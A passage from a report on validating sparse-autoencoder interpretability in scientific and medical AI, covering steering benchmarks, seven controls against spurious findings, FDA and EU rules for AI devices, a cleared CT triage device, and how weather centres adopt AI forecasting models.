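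Better feature labels seem to make steering with SAEs more effective. *Steering LLMs?* argues that an earlier benchmark, AxBench, underrated SAEs because it relied on poor feature labels. The researchers matched features with tags that people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They kept the 50 best matches and chose a separate steering strength for each. With tags from several of the sites, steering came close to AxBench's published score for LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights.

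However, that score came from different concepts, and the new tags may be easier, since prompting also did better on them. But when the judge rated only whether the text included the concept, sparse features did nearly as well as prompting, so easier tags probably do not explain the whole improvement. Prompting is still the best method overall, but it has no direct equivalent in a weather model or a pathology encoder, so the alternatives to SAEs are weaker there.

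Even with these replies, a feature's label is not reliable by itself. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat each label as a hypothesis about when a feature is active or what it does to the output. On that view, an SAE can be useful even if a probe does better on a predefined task, because the SAE can point to something nobody thought to label, such as the viral enhancer in Nucleotide Transformer.

### Seven controls and the mistakes they catch

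The controls begin with whether a feature matches its concept and end with whether an edit improves the output.

| Control | Mistake it catches | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out data | A match found by searching thousands of features | The same confounder is present in the new data |
| Matched confounders | A feature for the hospital or scanner labelled as one for disease | Nobody recorded the confounder |
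| Untrained network | Structure in the input mistaken for something the model learned | The model learned it but does not use it |
| Repeat training | A feature that depends on one random start | A confounder recurs in every training |
| Random directions of equal size | An effect that almost any disturbance would cause | The direction works, but its label is wrong |
| Linear baseline | Credit to the SAE for what a simpler method also achieves | Both methods use the same shortcut |
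| Measured output error | An edit that changes the output without making it more accurate | The edit fails in new conditions |

Testing on held-out data cannot replace matching samples on possible confounders. Suppose two hospitals contribute equal numbers of slides, and tumours appear in 90% of the slides from one and 10% of those from the other. A feature that identifies only the hospital will then predict tumours with an AUROC of 0.90, and will do so again on new slides from the same hospitals. Comparing slides only within each hospital reduces the AUROC to 0.5, which is chance level.

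The untrained copy should resemble the trained network as closely as possible. Heap and colleagues gave each random weight matrix the same mean and variance as its trained counterpart. On several measures, these copies were closer to the trained model than the model's own initial weights were. Repeating the training is most useful if researchers rerun the whole validation each time, as in the neutrino study.

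In steering experiments, the number of random directions used for comparison limits how strong the evidence can be. If the chosen direction is no better than a random one, it will still beat 19 random directions one time in 20. A researcher who tried 67 features and reports the best should compare it with the best of 67 random directions, not the average. Lamsiyah and colleagues also recommend a null edit, which runs the whole procedure without changing any feature and so reveals any damage the procedure itself causes.

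A fair linear baseline needs the same labels, layers and token positions as the SAE method. Even a probe that wins this comparison may predict the effect of an edit poorly. Suppose the second coordinate of an activation is zero on every available input. The outputs $F=x_1$ and $F=x_1+5x_2$ then agree on all the data, but raising $x_2$ by 1 leaves the first unchanged and raises the second by 5. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that no statistic computed only from activations and outputs, including a correlation or a probe's weights, can in general determine the effect of an edit.

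They also measured the problem in four combinations of language model and SAE. Among ablations that had an effect, a probe predicted the direction of the effect correctly in only 17% to 35% of cases. This is worse than chance, probably because the probe read only the last token and predicted no change when a feature was active elsewhere. The gradient, which Urquía-Calderón and colleagues also used to steer the Z boson, predicted the direction correctly in 91% to 97% of cases. It needs only one extra backward pass through the network, so using it to choose which features to test takes little compute.

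Guo and colleagues measured changes in the probability that a model assigns to an answer, so a scientific or medical model would still need the last control, which is to compare the edited output with real observations.

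## What regulators and forecasting centres require as evidence

Regulators and forecasting centres rely mainly on comparing a model's output with the right answer. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Union require evidence that a medical device works for its stated purpose, documentation of its design, and monitoring after sale. Weather centres compare AI forecasts with observations and with physics-based forecasts. None requires evidence from a model's activations, although such evidence could help decide which outputs to test.

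### US rules for medical devices

Makers of medium-risk devices usually apply to the FDA through the 510(k) procedure, which requires them to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, known as the predicate. Statutes and regulations set the binding requirements. For software that flags urgent scans, a regulation requires a description of the algorithm's inputs, outputs and main components, and results from tests specified in advance. The test data must include enough cases from important subgroups, such as those defined by confounders or imaging equipment.

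FDA also publishes guidance documents, which "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities", according to the agency's standard statement, quoted by the law firm Knobbe Martens. Under FDA's final guidance on planned changes to AI devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the manufacturer describes in advance what it will change and how it will assess each change. If FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. For example, a plan might allow retraining on images from a new scanner as long as sensitivity on a fixed test set stays above 90%.

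Broader guidance on developing and managing AI devices is less advanced. FDA issued a draft in January 2025 (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). It placed the final version on its fiscal 2026 B-list, for guidance to be published "as resources permit" (FDA, *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)*). Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for fiscal 2027, which may refer to this document.

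### Approving one use of a general model

FDA authorises a device for an intended use, but a foundation model has many possible uses, and good results for one use are not evidence that it works for the others. In August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices that addresses this problem. The consultancy Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) quotes the paper's central principle, which is to evaluate the finished device as configured for real use and "not the foundation model standing alone".

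This is practical for a device with a short list of possible outputs, since the manufacturer can test each one, but a report generator can write almost anything. FDA acknowledges in the paper, as quoted by RAPS (2026), that the range of inputs and outputs may be too large for testing on a representative sample. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that many manufacturers also build on another company's model and know little about its training data or architecture, which makes it hard to tell where an error came from.

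The FDA is considering an approach modelled on the training and licensing of doctors. Benchmarks would first test skills such as recognising emergencies, expressing uncertainty and giving consistent answers to reworded questions. Clinical confirmation would follow, ranging from tests on past patients' data to a prospective study. Shadow deployment, in which the device processes real cases but clinicians don't see its output, falls between the two.

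The developer of a foundation model could also give FDA a confidential file on its architecture, training data, known failures and plans for announcing updates. Filing would be voluntary and would not authorise the model for any use (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). FDA might accept more uncertainty before sale in return for more monitoring afterwards. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, observes that the agency has suggested this before but has been reluctant to do so.

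All of this is tentative. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes itself as neither draft nor final guidance, and the agency set a comment deadline of 19 October 2026.

### A device built on a foundation model

On 7 January 2026, FDA (2026) cleared Aidoc's device BriefCase-Triage: CARE Multi-triage CT Body. It flags CT scans of the chest, abdomen or pelvis that may show any of 11 urgent conditions, including appendicitis, bowel obstruction and injuries to the spleen or liver. The clearance covers notification only. Radiologists still read every scan, and the device cannot remove a scan from the queue or lower its priority. The predicate, the earlier device used for comparison in the FDA's review, flags only a tear in the wall of the aorta. Aidoc fine-tuned both devices from a foundation model and then locked them, so they do not learn during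 use.

According to Innolitics' transcription of the public summary of the evidence, Aidoc tested the device on 1,769 past scans from six US sites, with 280 scans for each condition, about half of them positive. Three senior radiologists determined the correct answers. The target was an AUROC above 0.95, and the results ranged from 0.974 for small bowel obstruction to 1.00 for spleen injury. The device took 45 seconds on average to send a notification.

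These results are for one condition at a time, but a radiologist receives the flags for all 11. If $q_j$ is the specificity for condition $j$ and the errors are independent, the share of scans with none of the conditions that still receive at least one flag is

$$1-q_1q_2\cdots q_{11}.$$

The table applies this formula to three of the device's five published settings.

| Setting | Sensitivity across conditions | Specificity across conditions | Scans with at least one false flag |
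|---|---|---|---|
| Favouring sensitivity | 94.8–100% | 87.2–97.9% | 56% |
| Balanced (default) | 94.0–99.3% | 95.7–99.3% | 24% |
| Favouring specificity | 87.7–96.6% | 98.6–100% | 3% |

The true shares are probably lower, because false flags for different conditions are likely to fall on the same scans. At the default setting the share could be as low as 4%, the false-positive rate for abscesses alone. The summary does not give the measured figure. Aidoc claims roughly ten times fewer false alerts than the best single-condition products, but the summary contains no such comparison.

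The summary also does not show how well the device works at hospitals that supplied no training data. The test scans were "distinct in time or center" from the training scans, so some may be later scans from hospitals that did supply training data. Aidoc lists how many scans came from each of four scanner manufacturers but publishes no results by manufacturer or site. FDA may have received those results, since the regulation requires the device's labelling to summarise results by relevant confounders.

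A breakdown by site would be useful because some positive scans may have come from a different source than the negative ones, which would make the source a confounder. In the liver injury test, all seven scans with no record of the patient's sex were positive. If missing records were unrelated to the diagnosis, the probability of this would be under 1%. All four such scans in the spleen test were also positive.

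The document also appears to contain clerical errors. It gives two sets of results for appendicitis, only one of which adds up to 280 scans. Its conclusion describes both devices as detecting pulmonary embolism, which neither does.

The clearance covers these 11 uses, not the foundation model itself. Aidoc needed another clearance from FDA for four further conditions, including a collapsed lung. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database lists no authorised change control plan for the first device, so Aidoc cannot use one to update the model without a new application.

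### European rules

In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation and a parallel regulation for laboratory tests, both already binding, require clinical evidence for a device's intended purpose. An independent organisation called a notified body assesses most diagnostic software before sale. The AI Act classes AI devices that need this assessment as high-risk and adds duties on training data, technical documentation, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

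Those additional duties do not apply yet, because an amendment known as the AI Omnibus postponed them. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. AI in medical devices must now comply from 2 August 2028, and stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, from 2 December 2027. The law firm Cobalt attributes the delay to unfinished technical standards and guidelines. Taylor Wessing (2026) describes a European Commission proposal to make the device rules the primary framework for medical AI, but the proposal is not law.

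The AI Act requires that users be able to interpret a high-risk system's output and use it appropriately, which is the closest it comes to requiring interpretability. A manufacturer could meet this requirement with clear instructions and well-calibrated probabilities, without examining any of the model's activations.

| Rule or document | Status | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| US regulation on triage software | Binding | Description of the algorithm, performance tests, results for subgroups |
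| FDA guidance on planned changes | Final, not binding | A list of changes and a test for each |
| FDA guidance on AI device management | Draft | Information on development, risks and data over the device's lifetime |
| FDA paper on generative AI | Discussion only | Comments on benchmarks, clinical tests and monitoring |
| EU device regulations | Binding | Clinical evidence and follow-up after sale |
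| EU AI Act, duties for medical devices | Adopted, apply from August 2028 | Data quality, documentation, oversight, accuracy and robustness |

### How weather centres adopt AI models

Weather centres set their own standards for using a new forecasting model and do not need a regulator's approval. They can check a forecast within days, whereas a hospital may wait years to learn whether a prediction of cancer relapse was right.

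ECMWF published experimental forecasts from its own AI model, AIFS, for more than a year before making it operational in February 2025. It added an ensemble version that July. It compares the forecasts with later analyses of the atmosphere and with measurements from weather stations and balloons, using many of the same scores as for its physics-based model. ECMWF runs the two models side by side. AIFS also depends on the physics-based system, which uses new observations to estimate the initial state of the atmosphere from which AIFS starts its forecasts.

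The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) made a set of AI models operational in December 2025. One, AIGFS, is a version of GraphCast that NOAA fine-tuned on its own analyses. NOAA announced that AIGFS predicted the tracks of tropical cyclones better than its physics-based model at longer lead times but predicted their intensity less well. It kept the physics-based model in operation and combined AI and physics-based forecasts in a hybrid ensemble of 62 members.

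Running models in parallel gives forecasters a fallback for the extremes that AI models tend to underpredict. It also produces much evidence on ordinary weather but little on rare events. Three months of twice-daily forecasts cover about 180 starting times but perhaps only a handful of intense cyclones. Neither centre requires an explanation of the model's internal features before using it.

### Where evidence from inside a model could help

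Developers often organise the evidence for a system's safety as an assurance case, a structured argument that links each safety claim to the tests that support it. Evidence from a model's activations could contribute to such a case in four ways.

Interpretability methods could identify confounders that nobody thought to test. The US regulation on triage software requires results for important subgroups, but somebody first has to decide which subgroups matter. In pathology, sparse features revealed that a classifier relied on tissue folds. A manufacturer that found such a feature could add slides with and without folds to its test set, and the regulator could then judge the device by its results on those slides.

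Sparse features can also help trace errors in training data, as they did with the viral enhancer in Nucleotide Transformer. In medicine, the same approach might reveal that test images had entered the pretraining data. In its discussion paper, FDA identifies such contamination as a problem with public benchmarks. A manufacturer that uses another company's model often cannot inspect the training data directly.

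A third use is to flag doubtful inputs while the device is running, as PolarBERT's uncertainty head or the triage study's hazard probe could. Such an alarm would become part of the device, so the manufacturer would have to report how many errors it catches and how many false alarms it raises at the hospitals that use the device.

The fourth use is to check updates. Suppose the old and new versions of a model each misread 30 of 1,000 reference scans, but removing scanner information changes five answers in the old version and 60 in the new one. The new version depends more on the scanner, so the manufacturer should test it separately on each type of scanner before release. This check requires access to the model's activations, so a manufacturer that reaches the model only through another company's online service could not perform it and might not know that the model had changed. In its paper,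 FDA asks how to handle such outside changes.

### Whether external validation is enough

There is a good case for relying only on tests of a device's output at hospitals that did not take part in its development. A device affects patients through what it does, whatever features it computes internally. An output test can detect an error from any cause, including one that no researcher has thought of, while an analysis of activations covers only what somebody has found and labelled. Sensitivity and specificity also mean the same thing for every device, but two sparse autoencoders trained on the same model can have largely different features. A manufacturer could also use plausible feature labels to make a weak device look well understood. Regulators approve drugs whose mechanism is unclear if trials show that they work, and could treat AI devices in the same way.

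The main weakness of this position is that a test measures performance only on the cases it includes. Suppose a device misses every injury in patients with a certain implant, and 1% of injured patients have one. A test with 140 positive scans, as in Aidoc's liver study, has about a one in four chance of including no patients with the implant. If it includes one or two, sensitivity falls by about one percentage point and the device still passes. A larger random sample would help, but if an internal analysis pointed to the implant, the manufacturer could collect 50 scans of patients who have it and measure the failure directly.

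Such an analysis would supplement external validation, not replace it. Even if a probe finds no trace of the scanner in the activations, the device could still fail at a new hospital for another reason. A feature that looks dangerous may also be harmless. PolarBERT, for example, encodes event quality, but its direction head does not depend on it. Requiring an internal analysis in all cases therefore seems premature. Regulators could more reasonably ask for one when the manufacturer makes a claim about the model's internals, for example that its predictions do not depend on the scanner. The evidence should then include ablations, random controls and results on the same tissue or patient imaged with different scanners.

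Steering needs a stricter rule because it changes what the device does. A manufacturer that steers a model to reduce missed findings has in effect built a new version, and must validate that version at the steering strength hospitals will use.
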